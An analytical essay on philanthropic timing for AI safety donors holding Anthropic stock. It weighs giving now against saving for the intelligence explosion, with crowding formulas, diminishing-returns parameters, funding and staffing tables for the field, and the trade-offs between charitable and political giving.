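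MacAskill and Davidson give reasons the bargains might disappoint. New money could crowd out existing donors, heavy spending could attract grifters or distort a field, and a richer world may leave fewer cheap ways to help. AI safety donors face the further problem that many of the bargains, such as cheap medicine, would do nothing to stop an AI from escaping human control, however valuable they are in other ways.

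Funders who move quickly also have to be good at funding, which takes practice. MacAskill thinks his whole argument might fail if AI can't speed up that practice. Carol N thinks that going quickly from small grants to huge ones doesn't work well, and gives MacKenzie Scott as the classic example of someone who has tried it. Even modest growth takes planning. Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors and makes AI safety grants, was looking for a chief operating officer to run its planned expansion from 35 to 70 employees, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 449*.

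The two sides are closer in practice than the figures of 5% and 30–50% suggest. Manifund quotes MacAskill comparing ordinary donations, investment, and preparation, meaning money spent now so that funders can give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. He thinks preparation will often look best. Carol N agrees, but adds that ordinary donations and preparation are much the same, because almost any grant made now gives a new organization time to grow and a funder some experience.

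If Carol N is right about that overlap, MacAskill's reasoning supports giving more than 5%. The overlap probably exists for some grants and not others. Paying a new policy group's salaries for three years leaves a team with contacts and a reputation, which a donor can build on in 2029. A one-off experiment on a model that nobody will use by then leaves much less to build on.

The hiring problem and the shortage of good grants mostly affect large donors, so the case for waiting is much weaker for small ones. Somebody with $2 million can fund a few good people this year without AI workers. MacAskill puts the opportunities worth taking now at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A small donor can't exhaust them, but one co-founder giving 5% by the end of 2029 would use up a good part of them. Many Anthropic employees are small donors, even though their combined wealth is enormous.

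Carol N thinks far more than hundreds of millions of dollars could be put to good use, and points to the roughly $20 billion that campaigns and their backers were expected to spend on the 2026 US elections. Having wise leaders in office during an intelligence explosion could matter a great deal. But the size of election spending shows only that campaigns can spend large sums. An extra million dollars may change very little in a race that already has fifty million, and whether it would do more good than the best safety grant depends on the race.

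### Preventing catastrophe or improving the future

Carol N traces much of the dispute between MacAskill and Mowshowitz to their different aims. On Carol N's reading, MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary so widely in quality that aiming for the best of them does far more good than preventing extinction. *Better Futures*, his 2025 essay series published through Forethought, is about improving the futures in which humanity survives.

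A calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the average future in which it survives is 10% as good as the best possible one. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best possible outcome. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.1 points to that 8%, while raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to 11% adds 0.8 points, eight times as much.

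Different assumptions reverse the result. If the chance of survival is 50% and surviving futures are on average 90% as good as the best possible one, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.9 points of expected value, while raising average quality by one point adds only 0.5. Neither calculation accounts for how hard these improvements are to achieve, and it may be far harder to make the whole future one point better than to make extinction one point less likely.

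These aims lead to different values of V, because later money may still do a lot to improve the future when it can do much less to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dollar given during the intelligence explosion does 0.15 times as much to prevent a catastrophe as a dollar given today, but 0.8 times as much to improve the future if we avoid one. If a dollar spent on prevention today does 1 unit of good, donors may still disagree about how much good a dollar spent on improving the future does today. The table compares such donors, assuming each picks the better use at each date.

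| Good done today by a dollar for better futures | Best use today | Best use later | Good done by a later dollar | V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | Prevention | Prevention | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | Prevention | Better futures | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | Either | Better futures | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | Better futures | Better futures | 4.00 | 0.80 |

In the earlier worked example, holding did as much good as giving now if V in the fast world was about 0.35. The donor in the second row has a higher V than that, even though they think prevention does twice as much good today. They would fund prevention if they gave now but switch to better futures if they waited. On these numbers, a donor reaches that threshold if a dollar for better futures does about 0.44 times as much good today as a dollar for prevention.

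A donor who has set shares aside strictly for AI safety can't switch to other work, so their V stays at 0.15 however valuable that work is. MacAskill's case is therefore partly a case for funding work other than AI safety. Donors who accept it should check whether they would be happy for their safety money to pay for, say, work on rules about who owns outer space.

The 0.8 could also be too high. People may already be making some of the choices that shape the long-run future. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an article by Forethought's James Tillman, describes how training data, company processes, user habits and public expectations could carry today's rules for AI behavior over into far more capable models. If that happens, improving the future also costs less before the explosion. If humans lose control of AI, money spent later can't improve much.

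### Is safety research more productive later?

Researchers debated when to do safety work long before anyone at a lab had billions to give. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that people worried about extinction should first build up the field and choose its direction, and leave most direct research until the danger is closer. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, accepted many of Ord's reasons but thought they left out the chance that AI would come early. Only people working now can do anything about a danger that arrives soon, while many others will be able to work on one that is fifty years away.

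He compared extra work on two problems, AI that arrives within 20 years and AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. His formula multiplies three ratios, for which he used the median guesses of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

- AI arriving soon was 0.22 times as likely as AI arriving later.
- Work done now was 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem, because people can see more clearly what it will need.
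- The later problem would receive 10 times as much work in total, so each extra unit of work on it would matter a tenth as much.

Together these give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3, so extra work on the early problem did about three times as much good. A second model assumed instead that work on a problem attracts more work, in proportion to the total already done. Researchers guessed that the later problem had received three times as much work so far, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so extra work on the later problem did about one and a half times as much good. Cotton-Barratt meant the two models to err in opposite directions, and he hesitated to take either result at face value.

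Someone who now moves the dividing line to 2030, and thinks AGI is as likely before it as after, would replace the 0.22 with 1. With the other guesses unchanged, the models give 15 and 3, and both results favor work that will help if AI comes soon. MacAskill seems less convinced. In January 2026 he and Mia Taylor published *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*.

Work for early scenarios could still be done during the explosion itself if research moves fast enough then. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* illustrates the speed required. In its scenario, a lab at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. To keep the danger below about 1% a month, safety research has to make the final model 57 times less dangerous, which means halving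 the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the lab puts all its computing power into safety, so the whole job takes at least 17.2 months.

If a donor's money arrives halfway through those 18 months, research at this rate would produce about three halvings in the remaining nine and make the final model less than nine times safer. No donor could buy all of a lab's computing power anyway. Research done before the halfway point would also have protected people during the first nine months, which later funding cannot do.

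The 2.9-month figure is based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks safety researchers can already do much more with current models than they could a few years ago. If stronger models doubled the pace again in the second half, those nine months would produce six halvings, as many as the full 18 months at the old rate.

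But a productivity gain that everyone shares may add little to the good a single donor's dollar does. If AI makes all safety research five times as productive, the donor's dollar buys five times as much research, but the total amount of research also grows fivefold, so each extra piece matters less. If η is 1, as Cotton-Barratt's models assume, the two effects cancel and the dollar does no more good than before. At the η of 0.7 that Cook and Corlouer used for research, the dollar does 1.6 times as much good, and at 0.5 it does 2.2 times as much. These figures apply to a field that does nearly all its research with the new tools.

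The first dollars spent in a field get close to the full fivefold gain if others are doing little research there with the new AI tools. So the case for saving is stronger for neglected subjects like population ethics than for alignment experiments, which the labs will presumably run in huge numbers with their own models.

### Which work has to start early

Whether a project can wait depends mostly on how much of the work is thinking. Carol N notes that a new organization needs time to work out what to do and to earn trust internally and externally. David Denkenberger, who researches how to feed people after global disasters, commented that some resilience work requires pilot factories or growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions. He wants this work done long before AGI because he expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher close to AGI.

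*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, makes a similar point about software. It argues for speeding up tools that improve human judgement and help groups cooperate. Funders can pay for data and computing power and make the tools easier to adopt. General AI progress limits how much funders can speed up these tools, but even a small head start could be decisive.

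| Work | What takes time | When to pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New research and policy organizations | Finding a purpose, hiring, earning trust | Now |
| Teams that choose grants | Practice, and seeing how earlier grants turned out | Now |
| Elections and laws | Dates that nobody can move, such as November 2028 | Well before each date |
| Food supplies after a disaster | Growing seasons and pilot factories | Now |
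| Tools for judgement and cooperation | Collecting data and persuading people to use them | Now |
| Biodefense | Little for the designs, a lot for the factories and equipment | Factories now, some designs later |
| Experiments on the newest AI models | The models don't exist yet | Methods now, most experiments later |
| Population ethics and social choice theory | Very little once AI can do the research | Mostly later |
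| Wider access to superintelligent advice | The advice doesn't exist yet | Later |

The work in the "later" rows can wait only if the answers arrive before people need them. A better theory of how groups should make decisions is little use to a government that chose its AI rules a year earlier. Donors saving for this work could pay a few people now to list the questions and the likely dates of the decisions, so that AI researchers have something to start on.

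A long lead time isn't always a reason to give now, either. A five-year doctorate that begins in 2027 ends in 2032, which is too late for someone who expects AI to outperform top experts in 2028. That person would do better to fund a three-month course for working engineers. The 2026 elections, which Carol N offered as an example in August, are already over.

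## What is a grant worth when many donors hold the same shares?

A donor who saves lab shares to give during the intelligence explosion will give at the same time as everyone else who saved the same shares. If the shares have risen tenfold by then, all of these donors will have ten times as much to give, and they will quickly fund the best projects in full.

### The crowding formula

Suppose every AI safety donor holds the same stock, all of them give the same fraction of their wealth each year, and nobody else funds the field. If the stock multiplies by R, total spending multiplies by R too, so each later dollar does V = 1/R^η times as much good as a dollar given today. The holder has R of these dollars for every dollar held back, so holding multiplies the good they do by:

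R × V = R × 1/R^η = R^(1 − η)

A tenfold rise in the shares multiplies the good a donor's grants do by 3.2 at η = 0.5, by 1 at η = 1, and by 0.32 at η = 1.5. At η = 1 the size of the rise makes no difference, because the donor still provides the same fraction of the field's money. When η is above 1, holders do less good the more their shares rise.

New donors reduce the gain further. If they multiply the pool by N on top of the rise in the stock, total spending grows by N × R, and the result is R^(1 − η) / N^η. At η = 1, that is simply 1/N. These are the results for a tenfold rise:

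| New donors multiply the pool by | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no new donors) | 3.2 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Some of the field's money is in other assets, which reduces the effect. If lab shares make up a fraction a of the money and the rest keeps its value, spending grows by a factor of aR + 1 − a when the shares rise by a factor of R. With half the money in lab shares and η at 1, a tenfold rise lets a holder do 1.8 times as much good. A larger rise could not more than double it, because the limit is 1/a, which is 2 in this case.

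Crowding explains much of the low V in the fast world of the earlier worked example, where R was 4 and V was 0.15. At η = 1, crowding alone lowers V to 0.25 before any new donors arrive. Arriving late and competing with new donors then need to lower V by only another 40%, from 0.25 to 0.15.

### Half of the funding, or one percent of it

Manifund's reply to MacAskill, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, gives an example with much larger numbers. A donor can give $1 billion this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding, or wait for the money to grow tenfold. But new AI donors may soon be giving $100 billion a year, and their shares would grow tenfold too. The donor's $10 billion would then be 1% of $1 trillion in total funding. If impact is proportional to a donor's share of funding, waiting does a fiftieth as much good as giving now. In the formula,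 R is 10 and N is 50, so total spending grows 500-fold.

The example assumes that η is 1. If η is 0.5, the formula gives 0.45 instead of 0.02. The example also compares totals that cover different ranges of causes. The $1 billion can only be half of the funding in a narrow field such as AI safety, since Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, according to a TechCrunch count that Canelakes cites. The $100 billion covers every cause that AI donors might support.

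Suppose 5% of the new money goes to AI safety. After a tenfold rise, the field gets $10 billion from this donor, $10 billion from its other existing donors and $50 billion from new ones. Spending has grown 35-fold, so waiting does 0.29 times as much good as giving now at η = 1, and 1.7 times as much at η = 0.5. Once the totals match, then, giving now is better in this example only if returns diminish fairly quickly.

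### The case for giving before the wave

In September 2025, Daniel Eth and Ethan Perez published *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now rather than later* on LessWrong. They advised people who plan to spend lab equity on reducing AI risk to sell it and donate most of the proceeds immediately. Perez has co-written many of Anthropic's safety papers, and Eth has written for Forethought, one of the charities the post recommends. They acknowledged that they had written a one-sided piece because they expected readers to already know the case for holding.

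Their main argument was crowding. They thought the AI safety community was worth tens of billions of dollars but gave away only a few percent of that each year, largely because its members couldn't sell their shares. They wrote that if Anthropic's valuation rose fivefold again, several employees might each set up a funder comparable to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which was then the largest in the field. The valuation rose by more than that within eight months.

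They also pointed out that opponents of AI regulation own technology stocks. Industry figures had announced plans to spend more than $100 million fighting regulation, while safety advocates spent roughly $10 million a year to influence US policy. If the outcome depends only on each side's share of the spending, another $10 million raises the safety side's share from 9% to 17%. Waiting until everyone is ten times richer and then adding $100 million has the same effect, so a political contest behaves as if η were 1. Holding benefits a donor only if their shares do better than the other side's investments.

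The $10 million figure is out of date. According to Canelakes, Anthropic alone gave Public First Action $40 million in 2026. Eth and Perez also expected money to matter less in politics once many voters choose candidates based on AI. Politicians would then follow public opinion more closely, though they might still turn to experts they had known for years.

They also argued that high lab returns go with short timelines. If the shares soar, donors will probably wish they had spent sooner, and if progress is slow, lab stock may be a poor investment anyway. The first half of this argument has held up well. Over the following year, Anthropic's price rose several-fold and the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines. The second half is less certain, because a lab can make a lot of money from AI that never transforms the economy.

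One reader added a reason specific to Anthropic. A donor who considers it the most responsible lab may find grants less urgent if Anthropic wins the AI race. If a more reckless lab takes the lead, grants become more urgent just as Anthropic's shares fall.

In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025), Kaufman reached a similar conclusion about timing, using the example of a charity whose other income jumps from $1 million to $10 million. Drawing on his experience running a biosecurity project, he argued that programs take time to grow, so early gifts are especially useful if they prepare an organization to spend larger sums later. He also regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

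A prediction market he cited put the median date for Anthropic's listing at June 2027. The listing came seven months before that, but most staff still can't sell most of their shares, so a small donor with other savings can still give before the bulk of staff donations arrive.

But large funders can also see the new money coming. As one reader of Kaufman's post noted, they should already have brought spending forward until a dollar did about as much good in either year, which would leave small donors little to gain. There are signs of this. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Asterisk that the organization wants to spend faster in response to the new money. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), but GiveWell recommends mostly global health charities, so this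 does not smooth funding for AI safety.

### How much money is coming?

*The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) estimates new giving at $37–100 billion a year, and Chuzeville's model starts from that estimate. The listing has since provided newer figures for Anthropic, which Canelakes collected from TechCrunch, the Associated Press and the prospectus, but the OpenAI figure is still Ransohoff's.

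| Source of money | Estimated value | When it can move | What the estimate assumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic co-founders | $112 billion at $83 a share | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | All seven keep a promise they can revoke |
| Anthropic staff | $23 billion at $95 | Mostly from spring 2027 | Staff have pledged this much stock |
| Anthropic's match | $53 billion at $95 | With the staff gifts | Average match of about 2.3 to 1 |
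| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion at $95 | No timetable yet | The company's fund keeps its 5% stake |
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion at the May valuation | Up to the foundation | It can sell its 26% stake at that value |

At the listing price, these add up to about $470 billion. Berger thinks a giving rate of 10% a year is reasonable, which would send $47 billion a year to charities, but he stresses that the range is very wide. At the 1–1.5% that wealthy people usually give, charities would receive only $5–7 billion a year.

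The Public Benefit Fund makes crowding worse if the shares rise. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% increase in value, and Canelakes puts the first trigger near $124.50 a share. The record price on 4 December was 33 cents below that. If the 50% increases compound, a tenfold rise would include five of them and could take the fund's stake from 5% to 15%. That stake would then be worth thirty times as much as before, while an employee's shares would be worth ten times as much.

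Most of this money may never reach AI safety. The co-founders haven't settled on recipients, and AsiaOne reports that at least one of them will give to Trump Accounts, a savings program for children. Anthropic the company has committed $200 million for research on AI and jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits, and $50 million for Bay Area charities, beginning with a food bank and a winter shelter. These company gifts are weak evidence of what staff will fund.

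Other causes are competing for the staff's attention. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* includes a proposal for spending $50 billion a year. Woo reports in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that philanthropies in overlooked areas such as wild animal welfare are talking to potential donors. Berger still expects historically large increases in giving to AI safety.

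A rough guess in a forum post implies that good AI safety work will receive about a fifth of what Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged. Including the match, their pledges are worth about $180 billion at the listing price. The table shows how many times larger AI safety spending would become, starting from the post's estimate of $1.6 billion in 2026 and assuming existing donors keep giving the same amount.

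| Share going to AI safety | Donors give 1.5% a year | Donors give 10% a year | Donors give 30% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 3.3 | 7.8 |
| 40% | 1.7 | 5.5 | 14.5 |

In the middle case, a dollar given after the wave does 31% as much good as one given before it if η is 1, and 55% as much if η is 0.5. The payout rate matters as much as the choice of cause. Donors with short timelines have a reason to give quickly, so the right-hand column is plausible.

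These figures also help judge Eth and Perez's advice in hindsight. Shareholders could have followed it in the February 2026 tender offer, when Anthropic's shares were worth about $259. At $114 in early December, the same stake was worth 4.4 times as much, assuming the ten-for-one split. At that price, the middle figure in the table rises to 4.1. Someone who sold and donated in February therefore gave up more than three-quarters of the money but, at η = 1, less than a tenth of the good it could have done. If η is 0.5, they gave up more than half of the good.

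### Crowding depends on what the donor funds

These totals cover AI safety as a whole, but the new money will reach some parts of the field much sooner than others. Transformer expects Anthropic staff to favor evaluations, alignment research and practical governance work, and to give little to groups that campaign for a pause in AI development. Donors to alignment research should therefore expect heavy crowding, while a donor to a pause campaign may face almost none. If the campaign's other supporters own no AI stocks, that donor keeps the full R when the shares rise, and so has a stronger reason than most to hold, unless the campaign has to succeed soon.

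Anthropic matches staff gifts only to registered charities, so much of the coming money can't go to lobbying groups or candidates. US law also caps what each person can give directly to a candidate. A donor can therefore expect the matched money to cause less crowding in politics, but these limits don't reduce crowding from political spending they don't cover.

### If the wave is small or late

People who work in philanthropy have heard predictions like this before. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), which expects AI wealth to be less transformative than people hope, lists three earlier sources of excitement: the Giving Pledge, the tens of billions of dollars in donor-advised funds, and MacKenzie Scott's giving. Scott did give away many billions, though, so such predictions can come true when the donor wants to move fast.

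Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told AsiaOne that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes. But he thinks AI donors may act with more urgency, because they see both great danger and great promise in the technology. In the discussion of Eth and Perez's post, one person recalled expecting far more AI safety donors after hundreds of experts signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Most didn't appear, perhaps partly because FTX's collapse had made other funders cautious.

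Delay may be more likely than refusal. According to a forum commenter who relied partly on private information, staff sold about $5 billion of shares for themselves in one Anthropic tender offer, but their donor-advised funds could sell only $250 million because of program limits.

A smaller wave weakens the case for giving early but doesn't reverse it, since existing donors would still crowd each other. The greater danger is that they all give early and no new donors replace them. Suppose existing donors spend a fraction f of their money now and the rest in one equally important later period. At η = 1, a dollar held for the later period does f / (1 − f) times as much good as a dollar given now. R cancels because it enlarges everyone's later budget equally.

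A dollar held for later does only 0.11 times as much good as a dollar given now if other donors give 10% now, and nine times as much if they give 90%. The two do equal good when others give half now, or two-thirds if there is only an even chance that money will still be useful later. If new donors arrive with as much as the whole existing pot would have grown to, the existing donors should give everything now. How much they should keep therefore depends mostly on how confident they are that the new money will come.

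### What donors could gain by coordinating

Each donor could decide better if they knew how much the others had already sold. In the earlier bet, the field's only stock has an even chance of tripling or falling to a fifth of its value. With η at 1, a small donor who sold while everyone else held would do 2.67 times as much good, in expectation, as one who held. That advantage shrinks as others sell, and it disappears when 62.5% of the field's wealth is in cash.

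At that point the field has 1.75 times its starting wealth if the stock triples and 0.7 times if it crashes. That is as good as a certain gain of 11%, while keeping everything in the stock is as good as a certain loss of 23%. Donors with the same goal can reach the better mix without a binding agreement, but they need to know roughly how much of the field's stock the others have sold, and few Anthropic employees have published their plans. An anonymous survey of how much stock employees had sold, and when they expected to give the rest, would provide most of that information.

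Donors can also trade with each other. Manifold's *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* would pair an employee who has shares but no cash with an outside donor who has cash and wants to own Anthropic stock. In its example, the employee wants to give $100,000 to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. The outside donor pays MATS now and holds the financial interest in the shares until they can be sold. Anthropic wasn't very interested when Manifold updated the proposal in April 2025. Outsiders can now buy the stock on Nasdaq, but swaps could still help staff during the lock-up if its terms allow them.

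A swap solves the timing problem, but if the outside donor also plans to fund AI safety, the field's funding still depends just as much on Anthropic's stock. To reduce that dependence, donors would have to swap with someone who doesn't fund AI safety or sell to ordinary investors.

A different kind of trade could help donors whose money is stuck in donor-advised funds. One donor could use their fund to support a registered charity that a second donor likes, while the second gives the same amount of cash from outside a fund to a political group that the first likes. A commenter suggested this to the person who regretted using such a fund, though donors would have to check that the fund's sponsor and the law allow it.

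Charities have a coordination problem of their own. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against every charity pitching Anthropic staff directly. Each charity has a reason to ask early, but an employee with a demanding job can't assess hundreds of requests and may put off deciding. Staff could avoid this by giving part of their money through a few shared funds that have different views and are open about what they plan to support. Several funds are better than one because donors who all followed the same advice would miss the same projects.

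## How much money can AI safety work absorb, and how quickly?

Shared funds would spare Anthropic staff hundreds of pitches, but the funds would still need good projects. A field's absorptive capacity is how much money it can spend in a year without a sharp drop in quality. If AI safety's capacity grew as fast as its donors' wealth, crowding would lower V much less than the crowding formula implies.

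### Spending and staff today

Philanthropic funding for AI safety has more than tripled in a year. In the table, Coefficient Giving's grant totals come from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and everything else comes from *ai safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 list of funders.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | 70 |
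| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | 2 |

The total, including a few smaller funders, is about $1.8 billion for 2026, compared with roughly $500 million in 2025. Some of the money is counted twice because funders also give to each other. Longview's figure is a guess that doubles its total for the first half of the year.

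Nearly all the growth comes from a few funders. SFF, which mainly gives away Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, granted about $42 million in 2023 and has given less each year since, according to its announcements. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, is down to about $3 million a year and warns of delays.

The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the hardest to interpret because its AI resilience program also covers pandemics, cyberattacks and AI's effects on young people. The program was finalizing more than $130 million in grants when its head, Zaremba, described its plans in *Resilience in the age of AI*. Across all its causes, the foundation approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). In all of 2025 it gave about $41 million, according to a New York Times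 report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Even the new pace is less than 1% of its assets a year.

The number of people in the field has grown much more slowly than the money. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 1,100 full-time workers, of whom 600 do technical research and 500 work on policy, governance and advocacy. It estimates growth of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the others. The same author counted 400 people in 2022, which implies growth of 40% a year, but the newer count includes groups that the old one missed. One reader noticed that the author kept revising past numbers upward, and suggested that the true number of technical researchers might be 1.5 to 2 times as high, which would bring the total to 1,400–1,700.

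The count includes government employees, who make up about an eighth of the field: 75 at Britain's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute had a budget of roughly £66 million in 2025, more than any private funder in the table except Coefficient.

Funding can triple while staff numbers grow by a third because grants have become larger and longer. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab that had about 10 staff in the 2025 count. At $500,000 a person, including overheads, $35 million a year would pay for 70 people, so Redwood would have to grow sevenfold or spend very heavily on computing to use it all. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years and plans to roughly triple its capacity. If it grows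 from 25 people to 75, the money comes to about $300,000 a person each year, which seems much more plausible.

Coefficient counts a grant in the year it commits the money, but a charity that receives a grant in 2026 may spend much of it in 2027 or later. The work that AI safety donors pay for in 2026 may therefore cost closer to $1 billion than $1.8 billion.

### Which shortages can money fix?

Donors can fix a shortage of computing power fastest. If an AI chip rents for $2.50 an hour, running 100 of them for a year costs $2.2 million. A thousand researchers who each used that many would spend $2.2 billion a year, more than all the field's funders expect to give in 2026. Coefficient already encourages its grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets. Computing can therefore absorb a lot of money almost immediately, but only if somebody has designed enough experiments worth running. Donors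 also can't rent models that the labs haven't released.

Grantmakers' time is harder to buy. A former Coefficient grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that only 30–60 people in the world work full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. At $1.8 billion a year, that is $30–60 million per person. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and it has sped up its decisions to compensate. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for him to start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

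Hiring more grantmakers seems to help within a year or so. Coefficient's technical safety team tripled its staff and raised its grants from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, and it judged that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If so, η was close to zero over that range. At an η of 1, the last dollar in 2025 would have done less than a third as much good as the last dollar in 2024. But the team was judging its own grants, most of which were too recent to have produced results. Its staff also grew along with its budget, so giving $140 million to the original three people would probably have done less good per dollar.

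Founders are scarce too. Coefficient Giving sees more promising projects than people to work on them, and its *Project Tailwind* is a call for people who could start ambitious safety organizations. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. With funding, a group like this can register and move into an office within months, but recruiting a good team probably takes a year or two.

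Coefficient thinks many lab employees could do more good by starting their own projects. The stock listing may make it easier for them to leave, since someone with $10 million in shares no longer needs a charity to match a lab salary. But people whose shares are still vesting have a strong reason to stay.

The shortage of senior researchers and managers will last longer. Plenty of junior people want to join. The training program MATS admits 4–7% of applicants, and many other research fellowships admit fewer than 3%. Together, such programs expect 2,000–2,500 fellows to finish in 2026, more than the whole field employed in 2025. Yet many programs leave places unfilled, so paying for more places wouldn't necessarily bring in more fellows.

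These fellows need supervisors. If each manager can supervise six people, 2,000 new researchers need more than 300 managers. A charity can hire a manager next month by offering higher pay, but that leaves another safety group with a vacancy unless the manager comes from a university, a company or an AI lab. Training new managers takes years. AI workers may reduce the need for junior staff sooner than the need for people who can choose a research direction and notice when a result is wrong.

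Trust with policymakers may take the longest to build. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, worked directly with senior officials for several years before it began building its own polling and press operation. Founders Pledge, which has recommended $100,000 for the think tank, believes the field has capacity but too little political organization to protect and use it. A donor who arrives in 2028 can commission a national poll within a week but can't buy a record of several years of useful advice to the same officials.

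### How good are the projects that miss out?

Funders still turn down work they like. Coefficient expects to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", because it wants to concentrate on its most important bets. The former grantmaker saw proposals fail or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them, even though they were probably good enough to fund. A donor who can assess such proposals independently may find cost-effective grants that they would miss by giving to Coefficient.

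In SFF's 2025 round, twelve advisers estimated how much good successive dollars would do at each organization, and SFF distributed $34.92 million. SFF (2025) then calculated where another $5 million or $15 million would have gone. The extra $15 million would have gone to more than fifty projects, at an average of about $260,000 each. METR would have received the most, $1.21 million.

This suggests that a moderately larger budget would have funded more of the same kind of work, with no sudden drop in quality. SFF has also often given more than it planned. Its main 2024 round distributed $19.86 million, above its estimate of $5–15 million, so its advisers and Tallinn apparently found more worth funding than they expected. But $15 million is less than 1% of what funders expect to give in 2026, and larger funders may have filled many of these gaps since.

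Coefficient estimates that the projects it recommends to outside donors typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as its main donors' last AI safety grants. Those projects include work that its main donors can't or won't fund, such as political advocacy. A new donor can therefore do better than the average dollar given late by avoiding causes that existing funders cover well. At an η of 1, a project three times as good makes up for a threefold increase in total funding.

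### Research charities and political work

Under US law, a 501(c)(3) charity can do research, teach the public and lobby to a limited extent, but it can't support candidates. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit can lobby without limit and do some election work. Money from donor-advised funds, private foundations and Anthropic's match goes mostly to 501(c)(3)s, so 501(c)(4)s depend on donors who give their own money directly.

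*if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* argues that lobbying groups are far shorter of money than research charities. It compares the more than $100 million that the AI industry spent lobbying the federal government in 2025 with $310,000 from the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4). The gap is real, but the figures compare a whole industry with a single group. Research charities can also make the case for regulation, within limits, and much of the industry's lobbying presumably concerns issues such as energy, chips and taxes.

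Election spending has grown much faster. By early 2026, Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, had raised $125 million, and Meta had put $65 million into its own committees. On the other side, Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action reached $40 million in 2026. If influence depends only on each side's share of this money, another $10 million would raise the safety side's share from 17% to 21%. In the 2025 example from Eth and Perez, the same amount raised it from 9% to 17%. The next dollar for elections therefore buys less than half as much influence as it did then, though the safety side still has much less money than its opponents.

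A comment under *ai policy 501 c 4 recommendations for individual donors* estimates, without giving a calculation, that some gifts to politicians and political committees do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. It adds that one recommended lobbying group, AIPN, already had funding for most of 2026. Small political groups may be short of money now, but a few million dollars could change that quickly.

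Political gifts have to do much more good per dollar than charitable ones to make up for losing Anthropic's match. An early employee with a 3:1 match can spend $1 to give a research charity $4 or a lobbying group $1. The lobbying group is the better choice only if it does more than four times as much good with each dollar. With a 1:1 match, it has to do more than twice as much. Once an employee has used the whole match, charitable gifts lose this advantage, so it makes sense to fund political gifts from the unmatched part of a fortune.

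Donors also can't save up direct gifts to candidates. In the 2026 federal elections, one person could give a candidate $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election, and a donor who gave nothing that year can't give double in 2028. Political committees have no such cap, but the best time to build an organization is well before the election it hopes to influence.

### How long would it take to spend $10 billion a year?

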